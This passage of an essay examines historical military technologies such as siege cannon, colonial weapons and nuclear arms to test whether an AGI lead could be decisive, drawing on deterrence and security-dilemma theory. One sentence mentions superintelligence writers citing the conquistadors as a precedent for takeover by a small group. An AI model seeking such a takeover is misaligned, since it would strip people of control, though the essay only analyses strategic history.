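# Decisive military technologies: what the historical cases show and how far they apply to advanced AI

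## The argument and how history can test it

A decisive weapon is one that by itself settles the outcome of a war, as opposed to a battle. Strategists have long disputed whether any such weapon has existed, and an old argument depends on the answer. According to this argument, if a rival is about to get a weapon with no defence, the side that lacks it faces a threat to its existence and must get the weapon too, strike first or submit. The natural test cases include the siege cannon of the fifteenth century, the weapons of colonial conquest, the tank, the bomber, the atomic bomb, and rockets and satellites. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union had one.

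Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that whoever first has artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people) might gain a large advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the danger of an all-out race comes from the expectation that such a lead would last. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. They often link it to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work.

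### Four steps, each of which can fail

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A weapon appears that the target cannot block when an attacker uses it (an undefendable weapon).
2. One side has it first.
3. That side can then destroy the other or dictate to it.
4. The side without it must therefore race, strike first or submit.

Americans argued in nearly these terms about the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the super". The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the advocates of a crash programme: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to be secure even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. They could argue this without showing that anyone could shoot the bomb down or that America would win the race.

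Whether a target can block a weapon depends partly on how much damage each hit does. On 28 August 1944 British defences shot down 97 of the 101 V-1 flying bombs that approached England, and four reached London. Each bomb carried less than a tonne of ordinary explosive, so the defence was a success. If those four had carried atomic warheads, shooting down the other 97 would not have prevented a catastrophe.

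Having a weapon first is an advantage only until rivals catch up. Lead time is how long one side has a usable form of the weapon before its rival does. It ends through diffusion, the spread of the weapon and the skill to use it to other states. A weapon in service may not yet be usable in this sense, and an army can use up its lead learning what the weapon can do. Tanks, combat aircraft and submarines were all in service by 1918, but Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer point out in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* that few First World War commanders saw them as more than novelties.

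A weapon can also be impossible to stop and still be far from decisive, as the long-range rockets of the Second World War were. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, one of the first essays on strategy after Hiroshima, observed that defences could not stop these rockets, but that they were extremely expensive and inaccurate, and each could strike only once.

The last step of the argument leaves out other options. A state without the weapon can also look for allies, scatter its forces and factories, threaten some other kind of harm, bargain, or wait and see. Striking first may be worse than any of these. Bismarck described preventive war, a war that a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, as committing suicide from fear of death. He also thought that no government that saw war as inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy pick the moment.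 Jervis quotes both remarks, and both are sensible, but choosing between them requires knowing whether war is inevitable, and a government usually doesn't know that.

### Battles, wars and states

People who call a weapon decisive often mean that it won a battle or a campaign, which may not be enough to win the war. Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, devastated Soviet forces but failed to win the war. Regens and colleagues suggest that planners tend to underestimate how well an enemy recovers if it has time. Winning a war also may not end the enemy state. In 2003, American forces with precision weapons and fast communications overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks, but Iraq survived as a state and the fighting went on for years.

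"Existence" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the lives of the population, the state's survival against conquest, the regime's hold on power, or the government's freedom to make its own policy. A government might reasonably risk a great war to keep its people alive, but it would be reckless to do so merely because it had fewer alliances to choose from.

States are also harder to destroy than people. Jervis recalls Adam Smith's answer to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". Jervis treats the loss of sovereignty as the worst result of being exploited, but even that is less dreadful when the victor shares the loser's culture or ideology, or when the losers expect to get richer. At the other extreme, he cites a French spokesman who in 1930 defined "security" broadly enough to include the world's respect for the nation and everything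 that made up its grandeur. On that definition, almost any new weapon in a rival's hands threatens a state's existence, so the argument would apply to far too many weapons.

### Blocking, matching and retaliating

A state facing a new weapon can try to block it, match it with a copy of its own, or threaten retaliation, which may not require the same weapon. If there is no defence against the weapon, the state can still try to match it or threaten retaliation.

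Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm greater than the attacker's gain. In 1946 many intelligent people overlooked this possibility. They reasoned that a country that could not strike first was bound to perish under atomic attack, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie replied that this reasoning rested on an unstated assumption that the attacker would not need to fear retaliation. An attacker that does need to fear it gains little by destroying its opponent's cities hours or days before losing its own. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there is a good chance, is enough to deter an attack. Three decades later Jervis reported general agreement that defence against nuclear weapons was impossible and that attack still made no sense, because the victim would destroy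 the attacker in turn.

All this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. William Borden, whose book *There Will Be No Time* came out within weeks of Brodie's, doubted it. He expected an atomic war to be a duel between air bases, in which a well-planned surprise attack would target the enemy's bombers before its cities, as Michael Gerson recounts in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Strategists now call that a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys the other side's means of retaliation before it can use them. The remedy is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Brodie's reasoning holds when a state has this ability, but when it doesn't, Borden's fear is reasonable and the argument for striking first regains much of its force.

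Matching has a weakness of its own. It takes time, and a state that is behind may not have any to spare.

### Why rivals arm when neither wants war

The fear of being caught without a weapon can do damage before anyone has built it. Jervis explains this through the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that large could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right, but the British tended to overlook the threat their own fleet already posed to German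 trade and colonies.

Jervis models the problem with the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player likes best that both disarm, next best to be armed alone, then that both arm, and least of all to be disarmed while the other is armed. Put values of 4, 3 and 2 on the better three outcomes (the numbers are only illustrations), write *d* for the worst, and let *p* be the chance that the rival disarms. Disarming is then the better choice when

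4*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

If *d*, the payoff from disarming when the rival does not, is 1, a state should disarm whenever it thinks the rival is more likely than not to disarm too. If *d* is −97, because national existence is at stake, the state needs to be more than 99 per cent sure that the rival will disarm. Claiming that a weapon cannot be defended against implies that *d* is very low, and almost no amount of trust will persuade a government that believes this to disarm. Jervis notes that states that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence and need not match every weapon a rival builds.

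The severity of the dilemma also depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with holding it. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first, which matters most for arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second, which matters most in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike first or absorb the blow, given the forces that already exist.

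His example contrasts 1914 with 1939. In 1914 both sides rushed to attack because they believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. In 1939 the French and British expected defence to dominate again and waited behind their lines. Both expectations proved wrong, which ought to make us cautious about predicting how a new technology will affect the balance between offence and defence. Theorists also disagree about how to measure that balance. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes one school that compares what attacker and defender must each spend, and another that considers this ratio unmeasurable and counts casualties or captured ground instead. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, doubts that perceptions of the balance make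 war much more likely.

The offence-defence balance is also distinct from whether an attack can be blocked. Nobody can block a nuclear attack, yet Jervis judges that secure nuclear forces have much the same effect as a strong defence: protection is fairly cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis.

That is close to what strategists mean by strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how it breaks down. Each side fears an attack and knows that the other does too, and these fears can compound until a small chance of war becomes a large one. Early American Atlas and Titan missiles created this kind of danger. Fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive,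 so in a crisis the United States had reason to fire early, and the Soviet Union, knowing this, had reason to fire even earlier. Schelling writes in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that the United States remedied this by giving up those missiles and concentrating on quick-launching ones in hardened silos and on submarines, which could survive a first strike.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay about Schelling's ideas, raises a serious objection to putting so much weight on hardware. It argues that military technology has seldom been the main cause of a war. Japan and the United States were heading towards war well before Pearl Harbor, and most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 mainly to deliberate political choices and less to mobilisation timetables. If that is right, a new weapon may change how much states would lose in a war without giving any of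 them a reason to fight one.

### Five questions and a biased sample

The argument makes claims that a historian can check, and five questions cover them:

1. Could the target block the weapon? An answer has to take in improvised defences as well as the ones that stood ready on the first day.
2. How long was the lead time? The clock starts when the holder can use the weapon and stops when the rival can.
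3. Could the holder make and deliver enough to matter? A handful of weapons, or a weapon that cannot reach the target, may be undefendable and still settle nothing.
4. What did the holder do with the advantage? It may have attacked, made demands, or done very little.
5. How did the side without it fare? It may have lost its people, its territory, its government or some of its freedom of action, or it may have come through intact.

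Asking all five questions about every weapon matters because it is easy to focus on what a gun did to a wall and overlook what happened to the state the wall protected.

The famous cases are a biased sample. People remember cannon, tanks and atomic bombs because they mattered, and most of the weapons that disappointed have been forgotten. Poison gas is a partial exception. In 1925 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart correctly saw the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines but, as Regens and colleagues note, overestimated gas. They find that in the century since 1914 new weapons have usually disturbed the existing way of fighting and only rarely transformed it. A list of celebrated weapons therefore can't show how often a new one proves decisive. Because such a list favours the argument, a case on it that contradicts the argument should count for more than one that supports it.

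A list of wars can also understate a new weapon's power. Blagden warns that in every war on record, at least one side thought the odds were good enough to gamble on. If a rival gave in to a new weapon without a fight, the case would not appear in the list, and the only evidence of the weapon's power might be what its holder demanded and got.

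## Siege cannon and the fall of the medieval wall, 1450 to 1600

The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini described the effect of siege cannon in terms close to the argument's third step. He wrote that it was very hard to dispossess a ruler while sieges were slow and uncertain, but that after the French brought their guns to Italy in 1494, "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it". *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) quotes him alongside Pierre Dubois, who complained early in the fourteenth century that taking a castle could use up a year and cost more than the conquest was worth. Strong kings therefore often accepted poor terms from weak lords. Guns took a century to change this, and the attacker's advantage lasted only about a century more.

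### From noise to breaches

Medieval builders made walls tall to keep out climbing soldiers and missiles from catapults. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, explain that it seemed wasteful to thicken a wall with stone that could raise it. These walls were vulnerable to heavy shot aimed near the base. Once the base cracked, the weight above brought the wall down, and the rubble slid into the ditch and gave the attackers a ramp.

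The first guns could not break down city walls. In 1326 the Florentine authorities ordered brass cannon and iron balls, in a document that McGaha, in *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe*, treats as the first unequivocal description of a cannon. For the rest of the century gunners mostly fired over walls at the houses behind them. Guns spread largely because they were cheap. In 1353 a gun cost 13s 4d, while a springald, a bolt-throwing engine, cost 66s 8d. Even in 1418, when the English brought many large bombards (the heaviest siege guns) to Rouen, the city held out for nearly six months and surrendered because its people were starving.

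Rogers dates the important improvements to between 1400 and 1430. The barrel of a large bombard was 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide in 1400, and at least 3 times as long by 1430. The gas pushes the ball for longer in a longer barrel, so the ball leaves faster. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a ball flying 40 per cent faster hits with about twice the energy. Crews also no longer had to seal the gun with wet mud and straw and wait for the mud to dry, as they had with the short guns. When one gunner fired three times in a day and hit three different targets, people suspected a pact with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage to Rome.

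Powder also improved when makers began to mix it wet and dry it into grains, a process called corning. Flame spreads quickly through the gaps between grains, and some gunners thought the new powder was three times as strong as the old. It was strong enough to burst a gun, which is probably why makers reduced the share of saltpetre. Meanwhile, gunsmiths learned to build long barrels from iron staves bound with hoops, like a cask, and smelters got more iron from the same ore by adding limestone. The price of cannon fell by about a third.

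Iron shot came into general use only after this, between the 1450s and the 1470s, along with cast bronze barrels, two-wheeled carriages and trunnions, the lugs on which a barrel pivots. Iron is nearly three times as dense as stone, so a much smaller gun could throw the same weight, and a team of horses could pull it. The biggest guns in Normandy and at Constantinople still threw stone, so the familiar picture of iron balls smashing castle walls fits Italy in 1494 better.

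### Normandy, 1449–50

Henry V of England had conquered Normandy between 1415 and 1419, and Charles VII of France took it back in a year, from August 1449 to August 1450. Harfleur, which had resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, surrendered to the French after seventeen days of bombardment. At Bayeux, the French guns pierced almost the whole wall in sixteen days. A contemporary English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, including Cherbourg, which had taken the English seven months to capture in 1418. The following year, the walls of Blaye, in the south-west, were down in many places after five days.

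Historians often credit French success in sieges to Jean and Gaspard Bureau, who ran the French artillery and protected their guns with trenches and earthworks. Rogers points out that the besiegers of Harfleur had used much the same method in 1415, and he credits the guns themselves instead.

In *Guns and Goddams*, an essay on the English occupation, Curry cautions that historians tend to find "the military revolution" in whichever period they study. Curry's garrison figures suggest a reason besides cannon why the English-held towns fell so fast. The English had to spread their soldiers over some forty-five places. Harfleur held 1,200 men just after its capture in 1415 but only 200 in the 1440s, and a town with 200 defenders may well surrender sooner than one with 1,200, even under the same bombardment. In April 1450 the French also destroyed an English relief army at Formigny, which left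 the remaining garrisons with little hope of relief.

By 1437 English guns could leave a stronghold indefensible, but the English were short of soldiers and the money to pay them. French guns helped France reconquer Normandy in a single year, when it might otherwise have taken many. England lost Normandy but was never itself in danger.

### Constantinople, 1453

The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople from 6 April to 29 May 1453. According to Tchaouchev's *Learning When to Fight* (2025), the Ottomans had up to 70 cannon and fired more than 5,000 shots, nearly a hundred a day. Orban, a Hungarian gunmaker, made the largest cannon. According to a well-known story, he had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor but left because the emperor could not pay him.

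The Ottomans used their guns in a new way. They grouped three or more to fire at one point and brought enough ammunition to keep firing, so the defenders had little time for repairs. The guns were no better than those of western Europe, and European gunsmiths cast some of them.

The walls were the best in Europe, and no besieger had broken through them on the landward side in the thousand years since their construction. An attacker faced a low wall, then an outer wall about 2 metres thick, then an inner wall up to 6 metres thick, and rubble from the first two would shield the base of the third. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series of essays on the history of fortification, the walls withstood the Ottoman guns in many places. Where the guns opened gaps, the garrison filled them with a stockade of timber and earth and repelled several assaults.

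Guns were only one of Constantinople's problems. Modern estimates usually put the defenders at 7,000 or 8,000 men and the Ottomans at 60,000 to 80,000. On 22 April Mehmed had about seventy ships dragged overland into the Golden Horn, the harbour that the Byzantines had closed with a chain, and the defenders had to take men from the land walls to watch the harbour side. They were counting on a Venetian fleet, but a ship that slipped out to look for it came back on 23 May without finding it. Six days later the Ottomans broke in at the battered section of the land wall.

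Earlier sieges offer a rough test of how much the cannon mattered at Constantinople in 1453. The Ottomans had blockaded the city for years in the 1390s and attacked it in 1422, with large armies and at best feeble guns, and had failed both times. That suggests they needed the guns of 1453. But the failed assaults of April and May 1453 suggest that a breach alone was not enough, and that a smaller army, or one threatened by a Venetian fleet, might have given up. The Byzantine Empire was also no longer a great power by then. It held only a half-empty capital, part of southern Greece and a few other small territories, because the Ottomans and others had taken the rest over the previous two centuries, mostly without effective siege artillery.

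The news changed how others fought. Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, demanded five or six hundred gunners for a planned campaign. Attackers also began to display their guns before a siege. At Bamburgh in Northumberland in 1464, the besiegers warned that they would behead a member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire at the wall, starting with the commander.

Tchaouchev measured how news of the fall of Constantinople in 1453 affected the number of sieges elsewhere. He collected 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, and used the cost of travel from Constantinople as a proxy for how soon each diocese heard a detailed account of the siege. In the decade after 1453, dioceses one standard deviation closer to the city by this measure had about one siege fewer on average. Tchaouchev's explanation is that both sides now agreed on what cannon could do, so more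 defenders negotiated. If so, part of the cannon's effect was to prevent sieges, which Blagden warned that a list of wars leaves out. The result also counts against the common view that an advantage for the attacker makes war more frequent. However, the Italian powers, who were among the first to hear the news, made a general peace at Lodi in 1454, which would also have reduced the number of sieges in the dioceses closer to Constantinople. The result survives Tchaouchev's tests of other explanations, including alliances against the Ottomans, but a single event in a single decade is weak evidence for a general rule.

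### Italy, 1494–95

Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps in September 1494 to claim the kingdom of Naples, with at least forty horse-drawn siege guns by the usual estimate. The castle of Monte San Giovanni, which had reputedly once survived a seven-year siege, fell after about eight hours of bombardment. Much of Italy yielded without a siege. Florence handed over its border fortresses, the king of Naples abdicated, and Charles entered the city of Naples on 22 February 1495.

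Guicciardini was right that states had become easier to lose, and the French soon lost Naples themselves. By the end of March, Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor had formed a league against France. Charles had to fight past the league's army at Fornovo in July to get home, and the main French force left in the south surrendered in 1496. Siege guns that could open a fortress in a day were not enough to hold a kingdom against a coalition that stood between the French army and France.

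### The angled bastion

Italians built effective defences against cannon before they had a theory of how to do it. When French guns breached the wall of Pisa in 1500, the assault troops failed to cross a ditch and earth rampart that the Pisans had dug behind the wall. Padua held off the Emperor Maximilian's huge siege train with similar works in 1509. Earth was cheap, and it absorbed shot that would have shattered stone.

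The permanent version became known as the *trace italienne*. Engineers sank a thick wall into a broad ditch, backed it with packed earth and sloped the ground outside up towards it, so that distant gunners could see little of the masonry. A low wall is easier to climb, so the defenders had to be able to shoot anyone who crossed the ditch. Soldiers on top of an old square tower could not see the ground directly below its outer face. The tower also blocked some of the fire from neighbouring towers, leaving a triangle of ground in front of it where attackers were safe. Round towers left a similar blind spot.

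The solution was to build over the triangle. An angled bastion is a platform shaped like an arrowhead, with two long faces that meet at a point and two short flanks that join it to the main wall. Each face lies along the line of fire from the flank of the next bastion, so a gun in that flank can sweep the whole face as well as the wall between the two bastions. If the bastions stand within range of one another all the way round the town, the defenders can fire on an attacker anywhere at the foot of the wall.

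Builders were working on an early bastioned fort at Nettuno, south of Rome, in 1501. Mangini and Petroff write that a general solution to siege cannon emerged in about 1525, after years of experiment, and Antwerp began its new walls in 1542. Sieges then grew long again. Ayton and Price, in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, describe wars that became strings of sieges and lasted for years, often with no clear result. Antwerp held out for about thirteen months before a blockade forced it to surrender to the Spanish in 1585.

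Rogers dates the attacker's advantage from the 1420s to 1440s until the 1520s to 1540s, or about a century. A stricter count would run from the late 1440s, when the French could break the strongest fortifications, to around 1525, or some 75 to 80 years. In Italy, six years passed between Charles's invasion and Pisa's rampart. The right figure depends on whether the defence has to be a finished fortress or whether any defence that works is enough.

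The historian Tonio Andrade, in a piece about *The Gunpowder Age* for the blog Page 99 Test (2016), argues that Chinese city walls had long been about ten times as thick as European ones, with sloping sides and a core of earth, and that even Europe's most powerful siege guns would have done little damage to them. He thinks Chinese guns stayed small because big ones would have been no use against such walls. The argument rests on a comparison of walls, since fifteenth-century European siege guns were never used in China, but the survival of much of Constantinople's inner wall is consistent with it. If Andrade is right, only a particular type of wall was defenceless against cannon, and Europeans, who had built it for good reasons, could replace it.

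### Did cannon kill small states?

Historians discuss these changes as the "military revolution". Michael Roberts introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe the drilled musketeers and growing armies of 1560 to 1660. Geoffrey Parker moved the start back and gave more weight to siege warfare, to help explain how Europeans came to conquer so much of the world. Rogers moved it back further, to the fourteenth century, and replaced the single revolution with a series of them in infantry, artillery, artillery fortresses and then the armies Roberts had described. He argued that each later revolution corrected an imbalance that the previous one had created.

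One version of the argument is that siege guns favoured larger states. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, held that they raised the fixed cost of defence beyond what local rulers could pay. A king with a siege train could subdue a province, tax it and buy more guns. Guns were expensive, and by 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on lances, bows and arrows. Rogers cites an estimate that real tax revenue per head in western Europe doubled between 1450 and 1500.

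Bastions then made defence even more expensive. Mangini and Petroff argue that it was most efficient to fortify a line of border towns that protected everything behind them, but that interior towns had an incentive to let others pay. A state could force those towns to contribute, while a league of cities could only ask. In their data on more than 6,000 European cities, artillery-proof fortifications cluster near borders, while older walls are spread more evenly. They also draw on Philip Hoffman, who argues that Europe's rulers kept competing militarily for so long only because war cost the rivals roughly the same.

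Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped all of Europe's states between 1100 and 1790 and found that the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres to about 290. The mean size more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the rise. Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, instead describe a Europe of hundreds of statelets in 1500 and only a handful of powerful nation states by 1800, which would seem to fit the theory that cannon favoured large states. Abramson also found that small states were more likely to survive than large ones, and that the arrival of cannon made no detectable difference to that. He argues that small states survived because they could be rich, and money bought guns and soldiers. In the fifteenth century Venice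 had 60 per cent more revenue than France.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, replied by combining Abramson's border data with data on wars. They found that war did much to enlarge the great powers between 1490 and 1790, but found little evidence that conquerors absorbed all the other states. The two results are compatible because France and Spain could grow by war while hundreds of small principalities survived, most of them inside the Holy Roman Empire.

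Kelly DeVries, a historian of early gunpowder weapons, has long disputed that the guns themselves explain much. Towns and nobles owned them as well as kings, and owning them did not guarantee success. Tchaouchev cites DeVries on commanders who trusted their guns so much that they brought too few cannonballs and had to finish the siege by older methods.

The states that did disappear give DeVries some support. Granada is the strongest case for the cannon's importance. Ferdinand and Isabella had about 180 guns, and between 1482 and 1492 they took strongholds that their predecessors had failed to take for centuries. Yet the conquest took ten years, and Granada's rulers were fighting one another for much of that time. Burgundy had some of the finest artillery in Europe, but it broke up in 1477 after its duke died in battle against an army of Lorrainers and Swiss infantry. France defeated Brittany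 in a war but completed the union through marriage.

When Florence threatened Siena in 1553, the city built modern defences and had too little money left to pay the soldiers it needed. The siege lasted from January 1554 to April 1555 and ended in starvation, although Mangini and Petroff write that Siena surrendered quickly. In most of these cases, a shortage of money, allies or heirs is easier to blame than a shortage of cannon. Bean's argument holds up best on money, but even there Venice is an exception, since it stayed independent until 1797.

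### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Between about 1450 and 1500, a town with an ordinary medieval wall could not. After that, a town that had time to dig could make a breach useless, and a bastioned fortress could hold out for months.
2. **How long was the lead time?** Attackers in general had an advantage for 75 to 100 years, but no state had the weapon to itself for anything like as long. The English had siege guns when they lost Normandy, and the Ottomans hired European founders. The leads that mattered were in skill and in the size of the siege train.
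3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** A large kingdom could by the 1440s. Moving the guns was the harder part until wheeled carriages and iron shot allowed smaller ones to do the same work.
4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** France, Spain and the Ottomans attacked, and they also used the threat of bombardment to get surrenders without a siege.
5. **How did the side without it fare?** Constantinople and Granada lost their independence, though both were already weak and isolated. England lost its French lands apart from Calais. Naples lost its king for a few months and recovered him with the help of allies. The cannon settled a great many sieges, but it is hard to find a war between strong states that it settled by itself.

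## Guns, steamships and colonial conquest

Siege cannon rarely settled wars between strong European states. Colonial wars are much better evidence that military technology can be decisive, because many of the societies that lacked European weapons lost their independence. Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914, by one count quoted in *Imperialism and Technology* (Headrick, 2010). Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, argues that new technology was necessary but not sufficient for the nineteenth-century part of this expansion. The political scientist J. C. Sharman finds that Europeans had no general military superiority in the three centuries before 1800. *Empires of the Weak* (Sharman, 2019)attributes their gains in that period to disease, local politics and a good deal of deference to stronger rulers.

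### Mexico, 1519–21

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was in ruins. Some writers on superintelligence treat the conquistadors as a precedent for a takeover by a small, better-equipped group. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour, crossbows and a few guns. The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, fought with clubs edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts flesh well but shatters on steel. This gave the Spaniards a very large advantage on open ground. At Otumba in July 1520, a few hundred exhausted Spaniards, with some twenty horses, no cannon and a body of local allies, defeated an army many times their size.

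Cortés's men were exhausted because the same weapons had failed them a week earlier. The Mexica had risen against the Spaniards in the city, and Cortés tried to slip out at night along a causeway, where horses could not charge and canoes could attack from both sides. By common estimates, he lost 800 to 1,200 Spaniards in the retreat, along with about 4,000 allies from Tlaxcala, a state to the east.

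Cortés returned in May 1521 and took the city after an eleven-week siege. The Spanish part of the army was no larger than before the retreat, at roughly 900 to 1,300 infantry, 86 horsemen and 16 cannon. But between 50,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies now fought beside it, at least 35 for every Spaniard. Tlaxcala had about 300,000 people and was surrounded by Aztec territory. It had fought the Spaniards in 1519 before its rulers decided to use them against the Mexica. After the disaster on the causeway, the Mexica offered Tlaxcala an alliance, and some Tlaxcalans wanted to accept. If Tlaxcala had accepted, the surviving Spaniards would have had no refuge.

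Smallpox arrived in 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, along with a large part of the city's population. It killed Tlaxcalans too, but most Spaniards had caught it as children and were immune.

Cortés also had a new weapon, thirteen small sailing warships that stopped canoes from bringing food across the lake. The design was Spanish, but Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers over the mountains. The Mexica could still win battles. On 30 June 1521 they captured and later killed at least forty Spaniards. Many of Cortés's allies went home, and the siege stalled until those allies came back.

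Steel and horses probably mattered in Mexico mainly because they made the Spaniards valuable allies. A thousand Spaniards probably could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans. But the Tlaxcalans had failed to defeat the Mexica on their own before the Spaniards arrived, so the weapons mattered too.

### Peru, 1532–72

Peru offers better evidence that weapons mattered. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa left his army outside the town and entered the square with several thousand attendants, few of whom carried weapons. The Spaniards attacked without warning, killed perhaps 2,000 or more and took Atahualpa prisoner. No Spaniard died, and no indigenous army helped Pizarro that day.

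Surprise explains much of this, and a civil war among the Incas explains much of what followed. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor in the 1520s, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar fought over the succession until shortly before Pizarro arrived. Huáscar's supporters then joined the Spaniards, as did peoples the Incas had recently conquered.

In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cusco with an army of perhaps 100,000. The garrison held out with the help of horses, steel and thousands of Andean allies. Manco's commanders did better in the mountains, where they trapped relief columns in ravines and rolled boulders onto them. An independent Inca state survived in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

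Similar weapons achieved much less elsewhere. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553, adopted horses and kept their independence until the 1880s. They had no emperor or capital for the Spaniards to capture. Headrick notes that other peoples of the American grasslands also stopped European expansion for a long time, and that the Portuguese in Africa failed to repeat what the Spaniards had done in Mexico and Peru. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas had helped them by killing the defenders, but in Africa local diseases killed the invaders.

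### Allies, consent and the sea before 1800

Geoffrey Parker and other historians have used the military revolution to help explain European expansion. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman objects that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined this revolution. They were tiny and seldom fought with massed musketeers. They depended on local allies and, in Asia, on the permission of rulers who could field far larger armies, as when the governments of Mughal India and Ming China let European merchants trade.

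Sharman concedes that Europeans dominated the oceans, but says they did so largely by default, because the great Asian empires cared mainly about land. Europeans had a harder time in coastal waters, where Headrick describes serious setbacks against the Ottomans, the Chinese and the Gulf Arab states.

India looks like an exception, since the British East India Company began conquering it in the mid-eighteenth century. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers, most of them Indian, defeated an army of around 50,000. But one of the opposing commanders had made a deal with the British and kept a large part of that army out of the fight. Headrick looked for a technological explanation of the conquest and found none, and credits tactics and organisation instead.

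The Company also benefited from Indian bankers' loans, and by the 1790s its revenue exceeded that of any other power in India. This weakens Sharman's case, because the ability to borrow, tax and move troops by sea was a European advantage even if both sides' muskets were much the same. But the Company's access to credit doesn't support the argument that weapons were decisive.

Neither Headrick nor Sharman thinks that superior guns explain most European conquests before 1800, so the case for decisive weapons has to rest mainly on the nineteenth century.

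### Steam, quinine and the machine gun

By about 1840 European expansion was running into difficulty. An Afghan rising destroyed a British army in 1842, and the French conquest of Algeria was proving very expensive. Headrick argues that industry then removed several obstacles at once. Steamboats could carry guns and troops up rivers against wind and current, and quinine made tropical Africa survivable for Europeans. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick, disease had often killed more than half of the Europeans on early expeditions into the African interior. In 1854 the crew of a steamer took quinine daily on a voyage up the Niger, and all the Europeans survived.

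Firearms improved last and fastest. Until the 1830s the British army used a musket much like the one its soldiers had carried at Blenheim in 1704. A soldier with a muzzle-loader usually stood to ram powder and ball down the barrel, and fired two or three shots a minute. Breech-loading rifles, which spread in the 1860s, let him load lying down and fire several times as fast. They were accurate at up to almost half a mile, according to CCCOnline's *Technology*, a history textbook. The Maxim gun of the 1880s used the recoil from each shot to load the next and fired about 500 rounds a minute. According to the same textbook, Europeans and Americans had a monopoly on such weapons for "a few decades".

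*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), cites quinine, a malaria drug, and the steamboat, a commercial invention, as evidence that general-purpose technology has often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. That seems right for Africa, where malaria could kill soldiers before they had a chance to use their machine guns.

### The First Opium War, 1839–42

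Britain went to war after Chinese officials seized and destroyed its merchants' opium. The fleet that arrived in June 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, four armed steamers and about 4,000 soldiers, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures, a history site. Reinforcements, many of them Indian, later brought the total to at least 12,000 soldiers and sailors. China had about 220,000 troops in the war but had to spread them along a coast that the British could attack at any point.

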